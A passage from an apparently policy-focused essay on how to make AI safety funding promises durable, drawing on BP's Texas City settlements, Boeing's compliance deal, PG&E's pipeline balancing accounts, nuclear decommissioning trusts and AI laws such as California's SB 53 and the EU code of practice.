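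The American institute had less funding to lose, but more of its original purpose was abandoned. Biden had set it up alongside an executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Congress had funded it only one year at a time, so Trump broke no multi-year commitment. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and examine foreign AI systems. Some of this continues the earlier work, and a new government is entitled to change the priorities. But a scientist who had joined to study how AI models might discriminate, for example, could no longer count on support for that work, even if her salary was safe.

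Neither institute has a pledge like those behind the vaccine bonds. In principle, Britain could sign a binding agreement to pay an independent institute £60 million a year for ten years. At IFFIm's 4.25% interest rate, a bond backed by those payments would raise about £480 million immediately, and the other £120 million would go on interest. Future governments would then owe the money to investors, whatever they thought of AI safety.

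But the institute couldn't usefully spend all the money now. Gavi can vaccinate children years earlier, but nobody can test the AI models of 2034 in 2027. The institute could buy some computing equipment early, but would have to save most of the rest. If it put the savings in government bonds at nearly the same rate, it would earn back much of the interest. It would also hold several hundred million pounds that a later minister might want.

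That makes the institute's legal status as important as the bond. Civil Service World describes it as a directorate of the science and technology department, so the minister would already control its savings. Law firm Osborne Clarke's article *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) says the institute will become an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run day to day. That would help a little, though ministers generally keep the power to reorganise such bodies. An independent charity with trustees whom ministers couldn't replace would be safer.

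If Britain created such a charity, it could skip the special bond. The Treasury could borrow £480 million itself, probably slightly more cheaply, and hand the money over at once, which would protect the institute just as well. The drawback for today's ministers is that the full £480 million would appear in their budget, whereas a pledge would leave most of the payments to their successors.

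## Safety spending required by courts and regulators: BP, Boeing and AI law

A company that has broken the law may have less freedom than a donor or a government to choose what it promises, because authorities can make safety spending a condition of settling the case. BP and Boeing both accepted such conditions after fatal accidents, and both changed chief executives while the authorities were pursuing them. No AI company has yet faced an order of this kind, but some laws that now apply to AI companies could turn a published promise into a legal duty.

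### BP's promises after the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring at least 170. The US Chemical Safety Board's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the disaster to cost-cutting, pressure to keep producing and a failure to invest.

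In September of that year, BP settled with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, BP paid a $21 million fine and agreed to correct the hazards inspectors had found, hire an outside auditor, and carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations. It had four years to finish.

The second promise was voluntary and concerned money. In *Texas City Final Report*, a December 2005 press release, BP said it expected to invest about $1 billion "to improve and maintain the site over the next five years". BP would have spent some of this money even without the explosion, because any refinery needs maintenance. The programme also covered plans to reconfigure the refinery and make it more efficient, which BP wanted for commercial reasons.

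Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in May 2007, having promised to refocus the company on safety, according to IMD's *The Macondo blowout*. Before taking over, he complained that BP's management style "made a virtue out of doing more for less", as The Irish Times' *New BP chief to focus on safety* reported. Unlike the dangerous successor in the lab example, who values safety less than the person who made the promise, Hayward said he valued it more.

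BP reached its spending figure. It reported spending more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009 (BP, 2012). It also did most of the work it had agreed with OSHA, which later accepted that BP had completed about 660 of the required actions.

Four more workers died at the refinery between July 2006 and October 2008. One was killed when the top blew off a pressure vessel, one was crushed by a lift, one was electrocuted while working on a light, and one was struck by a loader. Four deaths are too few to show whether the spending made the refinery safer, and nobody knows how many people would have died without it. But the deaths do show that BP's progress towards spending $1 billion was not enough evidence that the refinery was safe.

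### The unfinished repairs of 2009

OSHA began a new inspection in May 2009, four months before BP's deadline of 22 September. The day before the deadline, BP asked to clarify or extend its duties on five of the 660 actions. OSHA refused. At the end of October it accused BP in 270 notices of failing to correct known hazards and cited the company for 439 new violations, which it called wilful. It proposed fines totalling $87.4 million. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, said BP still believed it was in full compliance, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*.

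The gap between five disputed actions and 270 notices comes partly from counting, because OSHA issued a separate notice for each instance, all under just two provisions of the 2005 agreement. The two sides also disagreed about what BP had promised. BP had hired an expert to audit the pressure relief systems in two of the refinery's units and carried out all 100 recommendations, but OSHA thought the audit should have gone on to cover the remaining units. This disagreement resembles the argument over what OpenAI's 20% of compute meant. No judge decided who was right about the refinery, because BP settled in 2010 without admitting a breach.

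The 2005 agreement bound the company, so BP was still legally responsible for keeping it after Hayward replaced the chief executive under whom it was made. It is harder to say whether Hayward made the breach more or less likely. BP had its own explanation for the unfinished work, and neither side attributed it to the change of chief executive.

The US Department of Labor calculated the fine for the 270 notices at $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000 per notice. It later removed 29 duplicates, which left 241 notices and a total of $50.61 million. BP paid all of it, the largest fine OSHA had ever collected. The fine was about a tenth of the $500 million that BP set aside for the remaining work, so a company that could pay it instead of making the repairs would save money. BP still had to do the work after paying, and risked further fines if it didn't.

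### The $500 million agreement

BP signed a second agreement with OSHA in August 2010, after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported a record quarterly loss of $17 billion and announced that Robert Dudley would replace Hayward as CEO on 1 October (Wardell, 2010, *BP replaces CEO Hayward, reports $17 billion loss*). Hayward was therefore still CEO when BP signed the agreement, but the company carried out nearly all the work under Dudley.

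The US Department of Labor announced in *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) that BP would allocate "a minimum of $500 million" to protecting workers. OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) required BP to secure an allocation of $500 million for a list of specified work, make the money available whenever the work required it, and immediately find more if the work cost more. But the agreement has no term requiring BP to spend what was left if the work cost less. The $500 million therefore served more as a guarantee that managers could not use an exhausted budget as a reason to stop than as a minimum BP had to spend.

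The engineering terms were much more detailed than the financial ones. BP had to study every unit and work out how many extra layers of protection each hazard needed. A layer was a safeguard that made an accident ten times less likely or reduced the damage by a comparable amount. If a hazard needed three or more extra layers, meaning the risk was around a thousand times too high, BP had to start acting within 72 hours. Within 90 days, it had to have temporary protection equal to at least one layer in place or shut the process down, unless OSHA accepted another plan.

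The penalty from a shutdown, unlike a fixed fine, rises with the temptation to break the promise. If a unit earns $1 million a day, closing it costs BP $1 million a day, and if rising fuel prices increase its earnings to $2 million, the cost doubles.

BP nominated and paid outside experts to check the work, but OSHA could reject any of them. The experts had to send their quarterly reports to BP, OSHA and the workers' union at the same time, so BP's managers could not hold back bad news. They checked a random 10% sample of most of the work, and every hazard that needed three or more layers of protection. They were checking the engineering, and their instructions did not require them to establish how much of the $500 million BP had spent.

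The agreement also tied the refinery manager's pay and bonus to meeting the deadlines. OSHA could raise concerns with BP's board through a designated executive. After the two sides had tried negotiation and mediation, OSHA could ask a federal appeals court to order compliance, and BP promised not to oppose such an order. One clause excused delays caused by a hurricane, a war or another event beyond BP's reasonable control, but it did not mention low profits. BP had to report any such event within 15 days and received only as much extra time as it could show it needed.

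BP finished on schedule in March 2012, and in July OSHA announced that its inspections had confirmed BP's correction of all the failures covered by the 2010 agreement. This is good evidence, because OSHA was also the agency that had imposed the record fine. How much BP spent is much less clear. The company says it "allocated" the $500 million, but neither its closing statement nor OSHA's gives a total for actual spending. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, OSHA settle 270 citations at Texas City* reported that BP would spend the money between 2010 and 2016, so a good part of it was probably still unspent when the agreement ended.

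Better drafting explains at most part of the better result in 2012. BP had just paid a record fine, was trying to repair its reputation after the spill, and wanted to sell the refinery. In July 2012 it paid another $13 million to settle 409 of the 439 wilful citations, which Claims Journal (2012) described as removing a major obstacle to the sale.

### What happened to the duty when BP sold the refinery

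BP sold the refinery to Marathon Petroleum on 1 February 2013 as part of a deal worth an estimated $2.4 billion, according to BP (2013). The 2010 agreement bound a buyer only if the sale took place "during the term of this Agreement", and that term had ended almost eleven months earlier, on 12 March 2012.

The work was planned to take longer than the agreement. The refinery needed new automatic safety systems, which bring a process back under control before anything escapes. BP could install many of them only when a unit closed for scheduled maintenance, so many completion dates fell after the agreement's end, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*. The schedules attached to the agreement list 40 pieces of the refinery that needed such systems. BP had to finish work on 14 of them before the agreement expired. The provisional dates for the other 26 ran from 31 March 2013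 to 31 December 2016, all after the sale.

OSHA's finding in July 2012 therefore meant that BP had done the work due by then, not that all the equipment was in place. The agreement said BP could not treat the expiry date as a release from unfinished work. But by 2013 BP no longer ran the refinery, and the clause binding a buyer had lapsed. Marathon still had to follow the general federal standard for dangerous chemical processes, as any refinery does, and OSHA could have cited it under that standard. The special arrangement, with its outside experts, quarterly reports and agreed court order, had ended.

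A separate environmental settlement continued to apply after the refinery was sold. BP and the buyer went back to court, and a Marathon subsidiary called Blanchard Refining formally agreed to take on BP's obligations, according to a court document published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2013). The other set of duties did not transfer in the same sale because the drafters had tied it to a date.

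In 2016 a Marathon company sued BP, saying that BP had left thousands of pressure vessels untested and more than 500 electrical components below the required standard. IndustryWeek's *Marathon Sues BP Claiming Shoddy Maintenance at Refinery* (2016) reports that it wanted the cost of finishing inspections, repairs and upgrades that BP had allegedly promised to complete before the sale. BP replied that the suit was "nothing more" than an attempt to renegotiate the price, Energy Voice reported. The two companies settled in January 2018 on terms that the court filings did not disclose, according to Argus Media's *Marathon, BP settle Texas City dispute* (2018), so we don't know whether the claims were true. The suit concerned the sale contract, not the OSHA agreement, but it shows that a buyer who inherits unfinished safety work has the motive and the standing to sue over it.

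For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to selling a refinery would be moving its models and chips into a new subsidiary or selling them to a competitor. A duty to fund safety research would survive the transfer if it passed to whoever owned the chips, or if it lasted until the research was done. If the duty expired on a fixed date, the company would have a reason to delay the research until then.

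### Boeing's $455 million

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. American prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the aviation regulator about a flight control system involved in both crashes, and Boeing avoided a trial by settling in January 2021. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight, the Justice Department said the company had broken that settlement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme.

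Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, accept an independent monitor and invest at least $455 million in compliance and safety over three years. Kelly Ortberg replaced Dave Calhoun as chief executive in August. In December Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the plea deal because of how it handled the choice of the monitor. By the time Boeing and the Justice Department had negotiated another deal, the United States had a new president and the department had new leaders.

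In the agreement of May 2025, the department promised not to prosecute, and Boeing no longer had to plead guilty. Boeing still had to spend the $455 million, now on compliance, safety and quality programmes, as part of a package of about $1.1 billion that also included a fine and money for the victims' families. The amount therefore stayed the same even though Boeing had changed its chief executive and the original deal had been replaced. The checks on the spending became weaker, because the new agreement, which runs for two years, replaced the independent monitor with a compliance consultant whom Boeing hires.

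Judge O'Connor dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the department's request. He disagreed with the department's view of the public interest and thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable and keep passengers safe. Among other things, he criticized it for letting Boeing choose its own consultant. But he concluded that the law gave him no power to refuse the request.

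The Boeing agreement has weaker enforcement than BP's. OSHA could take its agreement with BP to court, and BP had promised not to resist the order. Boeing's agreement is a contract with prosecutors, so the Justice Department decides whether Boeing has broken it and whether to act. The department found a breach once before, in 2024, and eventually made another agreement. A recruit or passenger who relies on the $455 million therefore has to worry about changes of leadership at both Boeing and the agency that supervises it.

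The amount is also small for a company of Boeing's size. Even if Boeing spends all $455 million within two years, that is about $228 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion. The two-year period was still under way in 2026, so it is too early to judge the agreement by its results. Boeing's aircraft may well become safer in the meantime, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the required spending rather than from a new chief executive, closer supervision by the aviation regulator or fear of another accident.

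### Relabelling and diversion

Critics of spending requirements say a company can meet them without becoming safer, by wasting the money or by counting costs it would have paid anyway.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose an AI lab spends $100 million a year on safety research and another $60 million on filtering harmful content and protecting its computers from intruders, which it must do to keep its customers. A regulator wants to raise the research spending by half, so it orders the lab to spend $150 million a year on "safety". If the order covers both kinds of work, the lab is already spending $160 million, so it can cut research by a tenth, to $90 million, and still comply.

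The remedy is to define safety spending first, work out what the company spent under that definition last year, and set the requirement above that baseline. If only research counts, the lab has to spend another $50 million. An auditor then has to apply the same definition every year, or the company will gradually count other costs as safety spending. BP's billion dollars to "improve and maintain" a refinery had no baseline, so even an accurate total could not show how much of it was additional. It is also unclear how much of Boeing's $455 million is additional, since an aircraft manufacturer already spends a great deal on quality.

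Defining what counts as safety spending doesn't prevent waste. A manager who must spend $150 million by December could meet the requirement by hiring consultants, and a successor with no interest in safety would have little reason to hire good ones. Some regulators partly address this with accounts that return unspent money to customers, so a company gains nothing from underspending and has less need to rush. However, accountants still can't judge whether a research programme was worthwhile.

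The usual, more modest defence of a spending requirement is that it at least stops a company from moving the money elsewhere. Suppose a new chief executive wants to cut the lab's research budget from $100 million to $20 million to buy more chips for a product. A properly defined minimum of $100 million makes the cut illegal. He might still spend the money badly, but he no longer saves anything by neglecting the research, and since he has to pay for it anyway, he may as well get something useful. The requirement doesn't make him care about safety, but it removes the most common motive for breaking a safety promise.

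I find this defence convincing only for work that cannot be specified in advance. For a refinery, it is better to specify the repairs and have the company pay whatever they cost, as the 2010 agreement did. The required spending then serves only to prevent excuses, and the company gains nothing by relabelling maintenance costs as safety spending, because it must still make the repairs. Nobody can write a comparable list for five years of AI safety research, because what researchers should do in the third year depends on what they learn in the second. A regulator could still require some specific tasks, such as testing every new model for dangerous abilities before release. For the rest, an amount of money or compute may be the only requirement precise enough to enforce.

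### What AI law requires

AI companies do not operate under anything like the BP agreement, but three kinds of law come some way towards it.

| | Does it fix an amount? | Who can enforce it? | Can the company change the promise alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP agreement, 2010 | $500 million, or more if needed | OSHA, with a federal court | No |
| Boeing agreement, 2025 | $455 million | Justice Department | No |
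| California's SB 53 | No | State attorney general | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| EU code of practice | No, only "appropriate" resources | European Commission, through the AI Act | It can change its budget but not the duty |
| Law on deceptive claims | Only an amount the company has advertised | Federal and state authorities, sometimes investors | Usually, if it is open about the change |

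California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover danger thresholds, outside assessments, model security and internal governance, among other subjects, but it does not have to include a budget.

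If a company chose to put a budget in its framework, however, failing to provide the money could violate SB 53, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, including those responsible for managing serious risks. This addresses one of the problems at OpenAI, where former members of the Superalignment team risked losing their shares if they spoke out.

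However, a company can amend the framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A chief executive who wanted to halve a promised budget of $100 million would risk a fine of perhaps $1 million by doing it secretly, but could do it legally by publishing the amended framework and an explanation. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in much this way. The disclosure requirement gives staff and journalists something to respond to, which is an improvement on the climate targets that companies stopped mentioning, but it does not make the company wait before changing the framework, as a notice period would.

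The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than almost any other law or code to requiring a safety budget. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the chapter on the most capable models, signatories commit to having their management bodies oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information to the people responsible for managing serious risks.

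But "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount. The requirement can therefore rise with the danger, unlike OpenAI's fixed share of its 2023 compute, so a budget that was enough for last year's models may not be enough for this year's. However, a regulator who thinks a budget is too small has to prove it, probably against a company that knows far more about its own research. A cut from 10% of compute to 8% would be difficult to challenge, as would another small cut after it.

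Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's penalty. The fines are for breaching the AI Act, not the code itself, so a company that leaves the code keeps its legal duties and would have to show another way of meeting them. A company can cut its safety budget without asking permission, but it does not have the final say on whether the smaller budget is appropriate.

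American deception law, by contrast, applies to what a company has chosen to say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. States have similar laws, and California is already relying on one in its case against OpenAI. A company that claims to spend 20% of its compute on safety but spends 2% takes a clear legal risk.

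A broken promise is harder to punish than a false report. Saying "we will spend $100 million a year until 2030" is deceptive if the company never meant to do it. But if the company did mean it, and a new chief executive openly cancels the programme in 2028, the original statement was not a lie. The people who relied on the promise may also fall outside this kind of case, because a researcher who moved country for a job, for example, is not a consumer. She might have her own claim if the promise was in her contract, so researchers have a good reason to ask for it there.

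Investors can also sue over false statements, but they have to show that they lost money as a result. A company that secretly cuts its safety spending may be more profitable for a while. Share prices barely reacted when companies missed their climate targets, as discussed earlier, which suggests that damages would often be small. Courts also tend to treat vague assurances about safety as advertising that no sensible investor would rely on.

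The law on deception becomes much stronger after a company has been caught once. Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy promises in 2012 and accepted a formal order lasting 20 years. It could not rewrite that order as it could have rewritten its original promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC said it had violated the order. An AI company that settled a case about exaggerated safety spending might end up, as BP did, with a binding budget checked by an outsider, but the public would have to wait for the company to mislead people first.

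A law could instead set a minimum share from the start. In 2023 a group of prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets such a minimum. Legislators who wanted one would have to define safety, because a requirement as large as a third would give companies a strong incentive to stretch the definition. They would also have to define research and development. A lab that spends $900 million on it, including $200 million on safety, could comply by adding $150 million to safety, which would bring safety to $350 million out of $1,050 million. It could also comply without spending any more on safety, by moving $300 million of ordinary product work into another department's accounts and so reducing the total to $600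 million.

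## Ring-fenced safety money: Pacific Gas and Electric and nuclear decommissioning

A minimum safety budget achieves little if a company can keep whatever it doesn't spend. For years, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of California, collected money for pipeline safety through customers' bills with its regulator's approval, but nothing forced the company to spend that money on pipelines.

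### The San Bruno audit

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline burst under San Bruno, a city near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In January 2012 the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), opened a penalty case. Its staff blamed several failures, including a corporate culture that put profits ahead of safety (CPUC 2012).

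The staff's expert, Gary Harpster, had audited the part of PG&E that ran its large gas pipelines. *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (Morris, Foss and Reiger, 2013) presented his findings to the commission. He calculated that PG&E spent $156.5 million less than the commission had authorised between 1997 and 2010. About $117 million of the shortfall was in equipment and the rest in operations and maintenance. Over the same years the business earned more than $400 million above its authorised profit, and the underspending can explain only part of that surplus.

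PG&E had committed to replacing 15 miles of large pipeline a year, or 165 miles between 2000 and 2010, but replaced only 25. It also cut its use of the best inspection method, which sends a device full of sensors through the inside of a pipe, from an average of 125 miles a year between 2005 and 2008 to 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. Its engineers wrote that they would "strongly prefer" this method for pipes under higher stress but couldn't afford it at current funding. The pipe that burst had a bad weld from 1956, so the cuts did not create the defect, but federal investigators named PG&E's poor inspection programme as one reason nobody found it.

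On the day the penalty case opened, PG&E's president, Chris Johns, conceded that its past gas practices "were not what they should have been" (PG&E (2012)). The company still disputed the audit's figures. It hired the consultancy Brattle, whose *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* concluded that PG&E had spent at least as much as the commission authorised. PG&E's expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin, put the overspending at $304 million.

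The two experts were therefore about $460 million apart. They agreed almost completely on what PG&E had spent, but disagreed about what the commission had authorised. For most of the period, the commission had approved settlements that did not say how much was for equipment or maintenance, so each expert had to work out the amounts himself. PG&E spent $610 million on equipment from 2008 to 2010, and Morris and colleagues give three figures for the amount authorised.

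| Basis for the authorised amount | Authorised | PG&E's spending by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| O'Loughlin, from the revenue in the settlement | $335 million | $275 million over |
| PG&E's own budgets | $616 million | Slightly under |
| Harpster, from PG&E's forecasts to the regulator | $662 million | $52 million under |

The brief is one party's argument, and PG&E could fairly object that a forecast is not a promise. But the commission had stated the amounts for 2004, and both experts agreed that PG&E underspent by about $70 million that year. O'Loughlin also acknowledged that he had not answered the audit's chapters on budget cuts, because PG&E had not asked him to. As with OpenAI's 20% of compute, most of the dispute was about which figure to measure against, and the commission could have prevented it by setting an amount in writing for each year.

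The commission had long known that PG&E might not spend the money. In 1992 the commission's consumer advocates complained that PG&E had left some of its pipe replacement money unspent. The commission approved the company's full request anyway and expressed its "fervent hope" that PG&E would spend it all. In 2007 it was firmer about the smaller pipes that serve local streets, requiring PG&E to spend the replacement money on replacement or explain in detail why it hadn't. If the explanation was poor, the commission might refuse PG&E some money later.

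A second audit, by Overland Consulting in 2013, covered those local pipes. Overland could not establish exactly how PG&E had used the money and blamed ineffective management, according to Claims Journal. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid. In 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E's shareholders, including $850 million for safety work it ordered the company to do (Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations*).

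### The one-way balancing account

California also changed who keeps unspent money. In 2011 the state legislature considered a bill that would require a "one-way balancing account" for pipeline safety. The company uses this account to record how much safety money it collects and spends, and returns anything left over to customers at the end of the period. The account is called "one-way" because the company bears the cost of any overspending itself.

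The current law, *CA Pub Util Code Section 969* (Public.Law), requires a balancing account for inspecting large gas pipelines and making related repairs. Customers get back any unspent money, with interest, at the end of each rate period, which usually lasts a few years. The commission may instead choose a two-way account, which also lets the company recover overspending from customers later.

Suppose the commission authorises $100 million and customers pay it. The table shows what PG&E gains or loses, depending on how much it spends.

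| PG&E spends | No account | One-way account | Two-way account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | Keeps $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $120 million | Loses $20 million | Loses $20 million | $0 |

Without an account, a manager who skips $30 million of inspections adds $30 million to profits. With either kind of account, the $30 million goes back to customers, so the company gains nothing by skipping the work. The one-way version still gives PG&E a reason to stop at $100 million, even if its engineers find dangerous pipe that would cost another $20 million to fix. A two-way account removes that reason, but customers then pay for any waste.

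The same arrangement would remove the lab's reason for breaking its promise in the earlier example. If the lab had to give the unspent 20 to somebody else, it would save nothing by cancelling the research and would lose the 12 that the research is worth. Even a successor who valued the research at 4 would continue it. PG&E's customers are the natural recipients because they supplied the money. An AI company would have to choose a recipient, such as an independent research institute, and the recipient would need to be able to demand payment.

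Like the spending requirements imposed on BP and Boeing, this kind of account doesn't prevent waste. If PG&E has $30 million left near the end of the period, its profit is the same whether it repairs more pipes, pays for reports that nobody reads or returns the money. A manager who expects returning the money to shrink the next budget may well spend it on the reports instead.

The account also removes the reward for efficiency. If PG&E's engineers found a way to do all $100 million of planned work for $70 million, the company would have to return the remaining $30 million, just as it would if it had neglected the pipes. Regulators could let it keep a share of any savings, but they would then need their own engineers to tell savings from neglect.

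Equipment is more complicated than inspections because customers pay for a new pipe over many years and the company usually earns a profit on its investment. Under the tariff for one of its inspection accounts, PG&E therefore returns the charges on unspent investment, not the whole price of the equipment. The profit on equipment may also tempt a utility to replace a pipe when a cheaper repair would be enough.

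### Saving up to dismantle a reactor

PG&E settles its pipeline accounts every few years, but the owner of a nuclear reactor must save for work that may be forty years away. Decommissioning means taking a plant out of service safely and reducing its radioactivity until the regulator can release the site and end the licence. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025) cites a typical cost of $300 million to $400 million per reactor.

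An owner left alone would probably save too little. Suppose decommissioning will cost $400 million in 40 years, and savings grow by 2% a year after inflation. The owner can meet the bill by setting aside $6.6 million every year from the start. If it saves nothing for 30 years, it must set aside $36.5 million in each of the last ten. Five chief executives, serving six years each, could skip the deposits and report higher profits, leaving their successors to make the larger ones. By then the plant would be near the end of its life and might not earn enough to cover them. An owner that expected to sell the plant or go bankrupt before the work was due would have no financial reason to save.

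The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore required owners since 1988 to show where the money will come from. Before a plant starts up, its owner must set up an outside trust or provide another form of security, such as a guarantee from its parent company. The NRC's formula gives a minimum amount for each type of reactor, which owners must adjust every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. An owner may instead use its own estimate for the site if it is at least the minimum.

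The regulator finds shortfalls by comparing these amounts with the money in the trusts. Owners of working reactors report every two years, or every year if the plant is within five years of closing or involved in a merger. If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it before the next report, through extra payments, a parent guarantee, or growth in the fund. Once dismantling begins, the owner reports every year. It may then assume investment returns of at most 2% above inflation, and must provide additional security immediately if the total falls short.

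*Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (Kock, 2026) reported about $84 billion in trust for 94 working reactors at the end of 2024, and $11.5 billion for 23 that were being dismantled. The $11.5 billion may include some guarantees and bonds as well as cash, according to a note in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning*. NRC staff found no shortfall at any of the 117 reactors.

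A trust can pass the NRC's tests without holding enough to pay the full bill today. Beaver Valley Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, held $360 million at the end of 2024, and the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* projects $415 million by the time dismantling starts, compared with an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC does not count this as a shortfall because it also considers how quickly the owner will withdraw money and how much the rest will grow. At 2% a year above inflation, though, $415 million would take about 40 years to become $921 million.

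The trusts also depend on financial markets. The investment consultant Callan found that they held almost 100% of the total estimated cost in 2024, up from 82.5% two years earlier, largely because American shares had risen by 58%. A fall in share prices could reverse much of that gain. It would harm the trusts less than Anthropic's proposed fund, because most owners have years left to pay in more and the trusts do not depend on one company's shares.

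### Who may take money out

The owner can withdraw money only if the withdrawal passes three tests. Groom's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* sets them out. The money must pay for genuine decommissioning. Enough must remain to put the reactor in safe storage and keep it there if something goes wrong. The withdrawal must not make it harder for the owner to cover any shortfall. Before dismantling begins, the owner can use up to 3% of the fund, but must file a plan and a cost estimate before using another 20%.

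The NRC mostly checks these withdrawals afterwards. Nuehring found that only two licence holders had to notify it before taking money out for dismantling, and that NRC staff knew of only one. The NRC's financial staff check whether enough money remains, but they do not examine in detail how licence holders spent what they withdrew. Inspectors who visit each site at least once a year are responsible for that, but they have no financial training.

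These inspectors nevertheless caught four cases of misuse in 2023 and 2024, totaling $266,000. All four were at plants belonging to Holtec, which buys and dismantles closed reactors. At Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, Holtec had spent trust money on a chamber of commerce, Thanksgiving celebrations and a Fourth of July parade, according to the Plymouth Independent. Holtec said it had replaced the money and described the spending as part of its community work.

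The sums are tiny compared with the $11.5 billion in these trusts, but that is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a trained auditor might have found more. Repayment was also a mild deterrent, since an owner that only has to return misused money if inspectors find it risks little by misusing it.

Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, is a more relevant case for a change of leadership. Holtec acquired the plant in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. RadWaste Monitor's *Round up* (2024) reported that $53,500 of the $57,000 misused there went to "restart activities". But in 2025 Groom attributed the misuse to careless billing and community donations, and concluded that it was unrelated to work specific to the restart. Inspectors found further improper withdrawals in 2024. They did not settle when an owner that plans to restart a reactor must stop charging routine maintenance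 to the trust.

It is hard to decide which costs a decommissioning fund should cover because the same guard or repaired roof serves the plant whether the owner plans to dismantle it or run it. An AI company could create a similar problem by using a safety trust to pay engineers whose work helps both a safety team and a product team. The trust's rules would need to specify how to divide such costs, preferably before a new chief executive changed the plan.

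### When a plant is sold or its owner fails

Anyone who buys a reactor needs the NRC's approval to take over the licence, and also takes on the duty to decommission the plant. This is a better arrangement than BP's safety agreement at Texas City, which bound a buyer only until a fixed date. When Entergy sold Pilgrim to Holtec, Holtec became able to use the trust to pay for dismantling the plant.

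But the sale also widened what the trust could pay for. An NRC rule allowed the money to be spent only on dealing with radioactivity at the site, and the NRC gave Holtec an exemption to spend it on storing spent fuel and restoring the land as well. The state challenged both the transfer and the exemption in court (Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2020)). The exemption may have been reasonable, since somebody has to pay for these things too, but each extra use leaves less money for the original one. A new owner needs the regulator's permission to widen the trust's purpose, and the regulator may grant it.

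Holtec now reports every year on five sites, including Pilgrim and Palisades. All five met the NRC's funding requirements at the end of 2025, according to Holtec (2026).

If a reactor's owner goes bankrupt, money it put in an outside trust years earlier should still be available for decommissioning. Most deposits would be too old for the kind of claims that FTX's grantees faced, which reached back two years, and a payment that a licence requires is probably easier to defend than a gift. A parent company's guarantee is less reliable, because the parent may fail with its subsidiary. In 2011 the NRC changed its rules to reduce the likelihood of "legacy sites", plants whose owners cannot finish dismantling them for technical or financial reasons.

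However, the trust can pay out only what it holds. If Beaver Valley's owner had failed at the end of 2024 and nobody had taken its place, the fund would have been $561 million short of the estimated cost. Someone would have had to provide the rest or leave the reactor in storage while the fund grew.

### Money that nobody spends

The federal Nuclear Waste Fund has the opposite problem. Reactor owners paid fees into it to cover the permanent disposal of their spent fuel, which the federal government agreed to provide in return. But unlike the trustee of a decommissioning fund, the Department of Energy could not spend the money on disposal until Congress voted to release it.

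Since 1983 the fund has taken in $62.9 billion, more than half of it from interest and other investment income, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. It has spent $11.5 billion, including $7.5 billion on the first planned repository, mainly at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The plan met fierce opposition in Nevada, and Congress stopped funding it in the early 2010s. On 30 September 2025 the fund held $51.4 billion, and the country still had no permanent repository.

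In the financial year that ended that day, the fund gained $1.96 billion. The programme spent $22 million, equal to about four days of the fund's income, and some of the $22 million came from other sources. Only about $2 million was spent on the repository.

The money is safe in the sense that the government still records it as belonging to the fund, but the Treasury has in effect borrowed it for other purposes. Because of the delay, reactor owners also have to pay to keep storing the fuel. Holtec reported $143 million in decommissioning costs at Palisades for 2022 and 2023, of which $62 million was for managing spent fuel. While the federal fund goes unused, Holtec can recover such costs from the plant's own trust, which is smaller and has other costs to cover.

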